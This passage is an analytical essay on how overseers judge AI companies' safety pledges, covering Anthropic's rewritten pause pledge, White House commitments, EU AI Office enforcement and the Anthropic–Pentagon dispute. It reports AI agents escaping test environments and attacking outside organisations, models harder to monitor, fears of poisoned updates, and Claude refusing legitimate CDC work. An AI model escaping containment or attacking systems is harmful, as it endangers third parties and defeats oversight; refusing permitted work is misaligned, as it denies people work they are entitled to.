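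As many people understood it, the original pledge required Anthropic to pause regardless of what its rivals did, which is more than Kydd's game requires of a benign party. The new version is closer to what a benign company would want to promise. But a hostile company could make the same pledge, because it could always say that its rivals were not doing enough.

### What critics thought Anthropic had promised

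Since February, people have argued less about the new policy than about how firm the old one was. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) collects Habryka's statements and many others, including a 2023 exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, rebuked a critic for calling the conditions for a pause unclear. Hubinger pointed to a sentence in bold type on the policy's second page. He had argued for such policies at length in *RSPs are pauses done right*.

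Hubinger answered in 2026 that he had defended the clarity of the conditions and never claimed that they would not change. Karnofsky replied to critics that he had always written about escape clauses. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, both sides quoted his Carnegie primer. It states that developers will delay "if needed", without mentioning rivals, and later recommends a clause releasing them if a less careful company is about to overtake them.

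Anthropic's own escape clause had widened over time. Williams and Freund trace the changes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In May 2025, the month it brought in the third level, the company also narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It explained that the dangers came mainly from large numbers of users getting around a model's restrictions, not from employees stealing the model.

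Mowshowitz sees a pattern, because Anthropic employees had earlier given people the impression that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and it later did. He thinks the company benefited from both impressions and did nothing to correct them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI developers, said he had never believed the policy.

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Habryka thinks that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that a company should answer for breaking a promise. Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for announcing the change in advance. Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but warmed to it, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely. They still regret losing the possibility of one, because an actual pause would have been a credible sign of serious danger and another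 risk report will not be. They also observe that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

### What a rewritten promise tells an overseer

A safety pledge constrains a company only as much as the penalty for rewriting it does. Suppose that any company would gain 5 units of value from being trusted and lose 100 from a long pause, and that there is a one in five chance that the pledge will ever require such a pause. If a company would lose only 10 in reputation by rewriting the pledge, it will do that rather than pause. The average loss from making the pledge is then 2, less than the gain of 5, so both benign and hostile companies will make it. The loss from rewriting would have to exceed 25 to deter hostile companies. Even then, the pledge would distinguish benign companies from hostile ones only if benign companies minded pausing less.

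The audience for Anthropic's pledges could complain but could not fine the company. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but a developer may change the framework if it publishes its reasons. Anthropic meets such laws through a document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. By July 2026 it had issued four more versions of the policy, according to its changelog.

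The reversal is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the company is benign, and that 70 per cent of benign companies and 90 per cent of hostile ones would drop the pledge under the same pressure. After the reversal, its estimate that the company is benign should fall only to 54 per cent. But on those figures, the next pledge of this kind has about a one in five chance of surviving the same pressure. Even an overseer that believes the company means well therefore has reason to doubt such pledges.

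The timing is slight evidence that Anthropic was not trying to deceive people. Karnofsky writes that its leaders see a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years, and a company intent on deception could have kept the pledge until then. But keeping the pledge required little sacrifice while Anthropic was still below those thresholds.

According to Karnofsky, regulators could conclude from the news that companies' safety statements are cheap talk, or that Anthropic was admitting it could not keep risks low without regulation. He thinks both conclusions are mostly true. The second gives regulators more to act on. Williams and Freund argue that a company that blames a collective problem should press harder for rules that would solve it.

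### Scoring the White House commitments

The pause pledge drew attention because it was specific, unlike most promises from the same period. In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased weights and report their models' limitations. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

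Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched the 16 companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. A company scored a point only if its publications showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairings of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

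The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73, while Apple scored 13. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 for the others. The first seven signatories also scored higher than the next eight. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the first seven were already doing. If so, the scores partly measure what the companies would have done anyway.

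Companies scored worst on securing model weights, for which eleven received zero. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17 per cent in their abstract but 22.9 per cent in their results. Only the lower figure is consistent with their report that no company received the full score. The highest average, 92 per cent for marking AI-generated sound and images, is inflated because half of the companies made no models that generate them, and most of those companies received the full score for that reason.

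A score of zero does not prove that a company broke its commitments. Only one of the eight commitments was to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between transparency and security, but argue that at least one company had published something under each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without harm.

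Some points were also very easy to earn. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they also do when advertising them, so that point doesn't help an overseer decide which companies to trust. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing private information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. The commitment to protect children didn't specify what that required, and Meta received the point because it worked with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

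Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show they had been kept. For example, they suggest that each company report six months later on what it did and which of those actions it would not have taken without the commitment.

### The early access discussed at Bletchley

At the end of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that governments and leading companies would work together to test new models before and after release. Britain's new AI Safety Institute was to do much of the testing. The summit's published statement did not specify how early a company had to hand over a model or how much of it the institute could examine, and the lack of such terms led to a dispute.

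In April 2024 Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have allowed anything close to testing before release. Politico's sources said that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had not. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement, and that his company was working with the institute on how to do it.

Critics saw the delay as a broken promise. The companies could fairly answer that they had agreed to collaborate but that nobody had set a date. They could also cite practical obstacles, since a model may keep changing until shortly before launch and a new institute has to show that it can keep secrets. But a company that meant to avoid testing could have cited the same obstacles, so in April 2024 an overseer had little basis for judging whether a company was avoiding testing or had good reasons for the delay.

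In June 2024 Anthropic announced that the institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and in December the British and American institutes published a joint test of OpenAI's o1. These tests make it less likely that either company had been stalling to avoid scrutiny altogether, but they don't show that the institute had enough time or that an unfavourable result would have delayed a launch.

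### The exchange between David Sacks and Jack Clark

In October 2025 Clark published an essay, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, in which he compared advanced AI to a mysterious creature and said he was deeply afraid. He wanted developers to share more of what they knew and to listen to the public's worries. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, responded on X that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture usually means that a company shapes the rules to suit itself, often at its competitors' expense. Sacks held Anthropic mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups.

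Clark called the attack perplexing. A week later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a longer reply listing policies on which the company and the administration agreed. He said Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups, since they were among its most important customers. He also pointed out that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

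The exemption for small developers is the most useful evidence in the exchange, because a company that wanted to burden small rivals would have preferred a law without it. This counts against the simplest version of Sacks's charge, but less against a subtler version in which a large developer supports a light law to avoid a heavier one or to embarrass competitors of its own size. Sacks could also be right that differing state laws hurt start-ups, whatever Anthropic intended.

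Clark's essay could not establish his motives. He could have written it out of fear, or because he had noticed that fear was good for business. Both could be true, since a company can profit from rules that it sincerely thinks necessary. Sacks's critics likewise accused him of self-interest, pointing to his career as a technology investor.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump announced another set of voluntary promises. Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed them, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices. The administration signalled that it would not regulate the companies for now.

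Overseers could learn little about any of the six companies from their signing, since even a careless company might prefer a promise to a law. They would have learned more from a refusal, as with the testing pledge considered earlier. Amazon and Microsoft, which made the 2023 commitments, did not sign, but overseers can infer nothing from that unless the two companies had the chance to sign.

The period up to 7 October is too short to judge compliance. Anthropic and OpenAI had already said they were expanding their work with outside evaluators after a series of incidents with their systems, so that work cannot count as an effect of the accord. A company could also keep the promise with little effort. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, and no common rules set out what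 their reports must contain.

If the signatories followed the advice of Wang and colleagues, they would report their progress by the end of March 2027. The most informative thing they could report would be a profitable release that a company postponed because its evaluator asked for more time.

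## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

In July 2025 the European Union published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. It told developers what they would gain by signing and what to expect if they did not. This was a more explicit offer than the White House accord, whose signatories could hope, at most, that the administration would leave them alone. When an overseer sets the reward for a signal, it also influences which developers find the signal worth sending.

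The code rests on a binding law, the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 of the Act has required developers that put a new general-purpose model on the European market to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to include any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These developers must address dangers such as chemical and biological attacks, hacking and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Models on the market before August 2025 must comply by August 2027.

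Thirteen independent experts drafted the code, in a process with more than 1,400 participants. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, every developer can use the chapters on transparency and copyright to show that it complies with Article 53 of the AI Act. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model. The third chapter, on safety and security, concerns only the few developers covered by Article 55. The Commission maintains that the code creates no duties beyond those in the Act. Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the code as a way to show compliance until European technical standards arrive, in August 2027 or later.

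### What signing was worth

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and that they will receive "increased trust" because they are open about their methods. The Commission says it will assume good faith and help signatories catch up if they don't carry out every commitment immediately after signing. Companies that don't sign must show compliance another way, for instance by comparing their own measures with the code's. The Commission warns that they may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because it will know less about what they are doing.

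*EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm William Fry, described a potential two-tier system in which signatories had a year's protection even if they broke the rules and other companies had none. The Commission could not fine any company under these rules before 2 August 2026, whether or not it had signed, which made the protection less valuable. But a company with something to fix still had a reason to want the Commission's assurance that it would not hold early failures against signatories.

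That assurance made signing a poor signal of whether a developer was benign. Any developer benefits from simpler supervision, but only one that falls short of the code also benefits from a year of leniency. As with the sunk costs discussed earlier, making signing more burdensome would not have separated the two types, because the benign developer, with less to gain, would have been the first to decline.

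The Commission may not have minded attracting reluctant companies, since it wanted developers to follow a common procedure and report on it. The reward for signing changed when the year of leniency ended. Signatories may withdraw at any time, so staying on the list once the Commission can check compliance and impose fines is somewhat better evidence of good intentions than joining in 2025.

### The signatures and the refusals

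Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) listed Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the first signatories. By September 2026, the Commission's list showed that 21 companies, including Anthropic, had signed the whole code, while xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. The list did not include Meta or the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

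Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the code appeared, that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The Commission holds that the code stays within the Act. xAI said it supported AI safety but considered the copyright provisions an overreach and believed other parts of the code and the Act would harm innovation. The Commission replied that xAI would have to prove by other means that it met the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

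xAI's partial signature conveys more than a full one would have. A company that objected to all supervision would not have chosen the chapter with the heaviest safety commitments and rejected the other two. Its refusal of the copyright chapter may show that it wanted to use other people's work freely, or that it read copyright law differently, but neither bears much on whether it tests its models for dangerous abilities.

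Meta could also have signed only the safety chapter, and its decision not to is weak evidence that it disliked those commitments too. But a company that thinks a regulator is stretching the law has reason to reject the whole document, since signing part of it might look like accepting the regulator's interpretation. Most of Meta's large American rivals signed, so its refusal is stronger evidence than any of their signatures. If a benign developer could share the legal objection, though, the refusal should lower an overseer's trust only modestly.

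Later events showed no difference between the signatories and Meta either. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which signed the full code, and from Meta, the best-known company to refuse. The Commission had also opened an investigation in January 2026, under a different law, into sexually explicit images made with xAI's Grok on the social network X. These few cases can't show that the code had no effect on conduct. Companies with the most capable models have more opportunities for such incidents, and outsiders hear mainly about the ones that somebody discloses.

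### The Commission's new powers

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules through its AI Office. Article 91 of the Act lets it demand documents and information from a developer, and Article 92 lets it evaluate a model. Article 93 lets it require safety measures and, in extreme cases, restrict a model or remove it from the market (*The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

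Two days before the powers began, Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, described OpenAI's account of how its work matched the code. On 24 August, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler takes these requests as a sign that the office's previously very cooperative approach had changed. Mätzler is a lawyer who represents developers, and so knew that approach first-hand.

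Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later said in an interview that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and about twenty received questions on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* adds that the safety questions covered security, independent outside evaluation and monitoring models after release.

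The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which raises the question of whether companies had to answer. Mondaq explains that, for some other AI systems, a company may ignore a "simple" request and risks a fine only if it replies misleadingly. But developers of general-purpose models can face the larger fines for ignoring a request as well as for answering it falsely or incompletely. No company appears to have tested whether it could ignore a request. Virkkunen said that all the companies had replied and that the Commission was analysing their answers, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

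### Questions about the summer's incidents

By then the Commission was more urgently concerned about AI systems attacking outside organisations. During tests that summer, OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models had broken into three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could recall models. Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly mentioned this power in connection with particular incidents before.

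Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic Over Agents* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says that the AI Office sent requests to the two companies after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient. On 6 November the Office followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

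Virkkunen acknowledged that both companies had filed the incident reports the Act requires. But she said the reports were incomplete and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She did not accuse the companies of hiding information, and observed that developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. An overseer who overlooked this could easily take an incomplete report as evidence of bad faith.

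In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The companies may have a legal defence, because the Act exempts some research and the incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could instead treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research.

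President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and he would see two proceedings against American developers as further proof. The August requests do not fit that accusation well, because they also went to companies in Europe and Asia. dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that the recipients included several Chinese firms. OpenAI and Anthropic also stood out because of what their models had done.

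### Did signatories get gentler treatment?

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code but still faced the safety questions. This was consistent with the Commission's offer to focus on whether signatories followed the code, since it would need to check outside evaluation and monitoring to determine that. The Commission also had not promised to overlook attacks on other companies.

The Commission seems to have chosen which companies to question about copyright based more on their conduct than on whether they had signed the code. According to Mondaq, it sent its copyright questions to companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Publishing the summary and attending the talks take more work than signing, so they are a better basis for deciding whom to question. Signing might still have helped indirectly, since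 signatories have a regular forum with the AI Office, which chairs their taskforce.

Meta is the obvious comparison because it refused to sign the code and had its own incident, but Virkkunen named only OpenAI and Anthropic when she described the November questions. Either Meta's incident was less serious or the Commission was handling it separately. Until that is known, nobody can say whether refusing the code brought Meta the extra scrutiny the Commission had warned of. If signatories receive as many requests as everyone else, developers will have less reason to sign the next version of the code or trust the Commission's promises.

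### Compelled and volunteered answers

When a developer volunteers information, it chooses the subject, and an overseer may never learn what it left out. With a formal request, the overseer chooses. The AI Office could ask roughly ten companies about the same practices and compare their replies, and skipping a question would draw attention to it. The fine also makes a false statement in a reply more expensive than one in a blog post.

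An answer given under threat of a fine reveals little about a developer's motives. Suppose 60 per cent of benign developers and 20 per cent of hostile ones would publish, unasked, a detailed account of an attack by their own model. Such an account triples the odds that the developer is benign. If 98 per cent of benign developers and 90 per cent of hostile ones would give the same account in reply to a formal demand, it raises those odds by only 9 per cent. The overseer learns as much about the attack in either case. Overseers therefore have a reason to give developers some time to come forward before sending a demand, provided that the danger is not urgent.

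This works only if developers can safely volunteer information. Both companies that may face proceedings had publicly disclosed their incidents, and another company might conclude that it is safer to disclose less. The Commission can fairly reply that reporting serious incidents is a legal duty and that candour doesn't undo the harm. It could preserve the incentive to disclose by treating incidents that developers report promptly more leniently than those it learns about from the press. Virkkunen has also been sceptical of industry warnings about AI wiping out humanity. She told dpa that they could be part of the marketing, and that a company that considers its system very dangerous should not sell it.

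How much a compelled answer reveals also depends on the question. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that a developer can satisfy the code while disclosing little, because the code lets developers decide much of what is relevant. One of her examples comes from OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced public model. When Astra refused a dangerous task in a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. That choice is cautious, and OpenAI disclosed it, but the report presents it as though it were a technical detail. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points where developers make such judgments and to require them to explain each one.

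Virkkunen said that the Commission sent companies guidance on how to carry out an outside evaluation along with the August requests. The guidance should improve the evaluations, but it also shows a company with a poor evaluation what a good description of one would look like.

Fines can't guarantee honest answers either, unless somebody is likely to detect a lie. If the chance of detection is one in ten, a maximum fine of €600 million means an average loss of €60 million, which may be less than a developer would lose by admitting that a profitable model is unsafe. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil-society groups, with several researchers and members of the European Parliament, complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Until then,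 the AI Office can turn to people who know whether an answer is true, through one channel it has opened for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build products on the developers' models.

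## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, dealt with Anthropic as a customer, whereas the European Commission supervises AI developers under a law that sets out its powers. Early in 2026 the department and Anthropic failed to agree on what the military could do with the company's model, Claude, and the government responded by trying to cut Anthropic off from all federal work. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in California in August and losing in Washington in September. The rulings differed mainly because the California court read one statute as requiring a hostile motive, while the Washington court read a different statute as not requiring one.

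### The two restrictions

Much of what is public about the negotiation comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Both sides had filed emails and sworn statements before she wrote it, and the government disputed few of the facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning attacks by fully autonomous weapons.

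These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the Department asked Claude to do, so it relied on the Department's word.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Department platform. The Department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He told Michael that the limits were based on how the models behaved, and that he was not second-guessing the military's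 expertise.

Michael took the restrictions as a claim to authority. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get permission for an exception. Judge Lin described this as an offer to permit exceptions, and found no evidence that the company wanted any say over operations beyond the two restrictions. Michael wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". His reading was harsh but had some basis, because a commander who must call a supplier for an exception needs the supplier's approval.

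On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary, ordered that every Department contract for AI services include "any lawful use". The order covered all suppliers, so it was weak evidence of what he meant to do with Claude. If 95 per cent of departments planning one of the forbidden uses would insist on the clause, and 80 per cent of other departments would too, the demand should have raised an initial estimate of 10 per cent that the Department had such a plan to only 12 per cent. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Department and its principle of lawful use. But a use that Amodei thought the law had failed to anticipate could still be lawful, so Michael's assurance did not answer the objection.

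Both sides also argued in public. In January, Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and in February he discussed the subject with The New York Times. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying the Department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Michael and Amodei both mentioned the "noise" in their emails, which otherwise remained polite.

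### The ultimatum and the refusal

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, the day Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, described the meeting in a statement that the government did not dispute. By her account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the Department. He did not say Claude was unsafe or open to tampering.

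He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would shut it out of government work and designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers who might let an adversary sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions.

Judge Lin found the two threats inconsistent, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential. They are easier to reconcile if Hegseth feared depending on a supplier that might refuse him, because the more the military needed Claude, the more harm a refusal would do. They are much harder to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, since an official who expected a company to corrupt its software would be unlikely to force it to keep supplying that software.

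On 26 February Amodei refused in a public statement, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Department the access it wanted. He accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. He had offered several times to help the Department move to another supplier.

The refusal was a costly signal. It put the $200 million agreement at risk, and Anthropic later estimated that the government's orders could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Few companies would risk that much for limits they did not care about, so outsiders had good reason to think that Anthropic was sincere. But this did little to reassure the Department, because a supplier that would give up billions for a principle might also stand by it in the middle of a war. In the models of trust discussed earlier, the other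 side can safely rely on a benign party, but here the same sacrifice was evidence both that the company meant well and that it might refuse an order.

### The exclusion orders

President Trump responded on 27 February at 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline. In a post on Truth Social, he told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Department up to six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and said it had tried to strong-arm the military into obeying its terms of service.

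About an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk. He also barred every business that worked with the military from any commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defence. Amodei had described his limits as caution about an unreliable technology, but Hegseth wrote that the company's "true objective" was to seize a veto over military operations, and accused it of duplicity and arrogance.

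Amodei was no more generous in an internal memo written the same day, which The Information later published. He told staff that the Department disfavoured Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had kept to its red lines. Each man said he was acting on principle and attributed worse motives to the other, though their accusations were more about power and political loyalty than hatred.

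The formal reasons came afterwards, in a four-page memorandum on the risk that Michael completed on 2 March, the next business day. Hegseth signed the designation under two separate statutes on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. That morning Michael had sent Amodei new contract language with the message "I think we are very close here". The company sued in both courts on 9 March.

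### The evidence for the Department's fear

Michael wrote in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation if the company felt that the military had crossed one of its red lines. The Department would then be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Two incidents gave some support to the fear of a refusal.

In 2025 Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, which has more restrictions than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with its partners to solve the problem. Judge Lin saw no sign that the CDC suspected malice or even negligence. Still, the refusals showed that Claude could interfere with legitimate government work without anyone at Anthropic intending it.

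In the other incident, according to Michael, an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned Claude's role in a military operation while talking to another of the Department's software suppliers. The evidence before Judge Lin did not show whether the executive was worried about ethics, law or the model's competence. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop Claude's use in the operation, and Amodei had told the Department before the exclusion that the company did not object to that use. Officials could reasonably have found the question disturbing, since it suggested that someone at a supplier was reviewing their operations, but asking it was very different from disabling a weapon.

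A contributor to Lawfare thought that Claude's reliability was worrying from the government's point of view, but that the designation went beyond what the law allowed. The incidents support a fear of open refusal more than a fear of sabotage. A company that planned sabotage would have had good reason to sign the contract and keep quiet. If 30 per cent of honest companies with Anthropic's worries would have refused in public, but only 10 per cent of companies planning sabotage would have, the refusal should have cut the odds of sabotage to a third of what they were before. The government's lawyers argued the opposite, that Anthropic's hostile public statements raised the risk that it would turn to sabotage if it could not get its way in the negotiations.

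### Could Anthropic change a deployed model?

Anthropic can influence what Claude does by training it, by adding separate software that detects harmful use, and by making customers agree to a usage policy. On the commercial version, the detection software can sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, it cannot block anything and only records a risk score for each prompt, which Anthropic cannot see.

Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, stated under oath that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Department has deployed it. The model also does not change on its own. To replace it, Anthropic must train a new one, which the Department and outside cloud providers test before anyone may use it in operations.

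The government's account changed as this evidence came in. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael said it was reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers had written that access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern", and that the danger was a new version that Anthropic might have secretly "poisoned".

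Ramasamy works for Anthropic, so his statement was not independent verification. But the Department ran the systems he described and had a strong reason to contradict him if he was wrong. It had also announced an audit of the Anthropic software it already held, and did not claim to have found tampering. Once the facts about control were clear, the Department kept the exclusion but gave a different argument for it.

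The fear of a poisoned update is harder to settle, since a model that nobody can alter after delivery may still refuse a task because of how Anthropic trained it. Tests can find common refusals but may miss rare ones. If Claude refused one realistic request in a thousand, a thousand test requests would have a 63 per cent chance of revealing it, and testers would need about three thousand for a 95 per cent chance. They would also have to think of the right kind of request, because a refusal that occurred only in a war with a particular country might never appear in a test that left that country out.

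The Department did not show that its tests were too weak to find such problems. It also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its remaining technical worry was therefore a good reason to test every supplier's models thoroughly. It did not explain why Anthropic alone was dangerous, so that claim had to rest on what officials believed about the company.

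### The California ruling

Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's orders on 26 March and ruled mostly in Anthropic's favour on 27 August. The statute in her case, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system, for example by maliciously adding a function the Department does not want. She held that this refers to covert attacks. A supplier that openly insists on a contract term does not become an adversary, even if the Department trusts it less as a result.

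She also found that the Department had skipped the safeguards that Congress attached to the power. The law required Hegseth to consider less drastic measures, but the government's documents did not discuss any. The Department's own rules required a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Anthropic had no chance to respond before the exclusion, although it could easily have corrected Michael's mistake about its control of deployed models.

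The government's motive was central to the claim that it had punished Anthropic for its speech. Judge Lin pointed out that the two restrictions had been in place for two years, and that nobody had recorded any concern about a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. In April, White House officials also discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos.

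Her strongest evidence that the fear of sabotage was not genuine was Michael's email of 4 March, which showed him still pursuing a contract two days after he had described the company as an unacceptable threat. If an official who really expected sabotage had a 5% chance of still pursuing a contract, and one who did not expect it had a 60% chance, the email would cut the odds that Michael's fear was genuine to a twelfth of what they were before. The email is weaker evidence against the claim that he feared an open refusal, because a contract without the restrictions would have made a refusal less likely.

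The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private, and that it would not have kept negotiating if speech had been the problem. Judge Lin thought the continuing talks proved that speech was the problem. In her view, officials would have quietly made a deal with Anthropic after punishing it in public.

One part of her reasoning is weaker. The government's lawyers had written that Anthropic could secretly alter a model in advance, whatever rights the contract gave the Department. She took this as an admission that the company would have been excluded even if it had accepted the terms. But Hegseth's ultimatum had offered to let the company avoid exclusion by accepting them, and the lawyers may only have meant that a contract could not remove every risk.

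Although Anthropic won on other points, Judge Lin rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Department free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The Pentagon made the other designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic had to challenge it separately, in the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial control of military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. However, it acknowledged that the case raised "novel and difficult questions",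 including what counts as a supply chain risk, as quoted in NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

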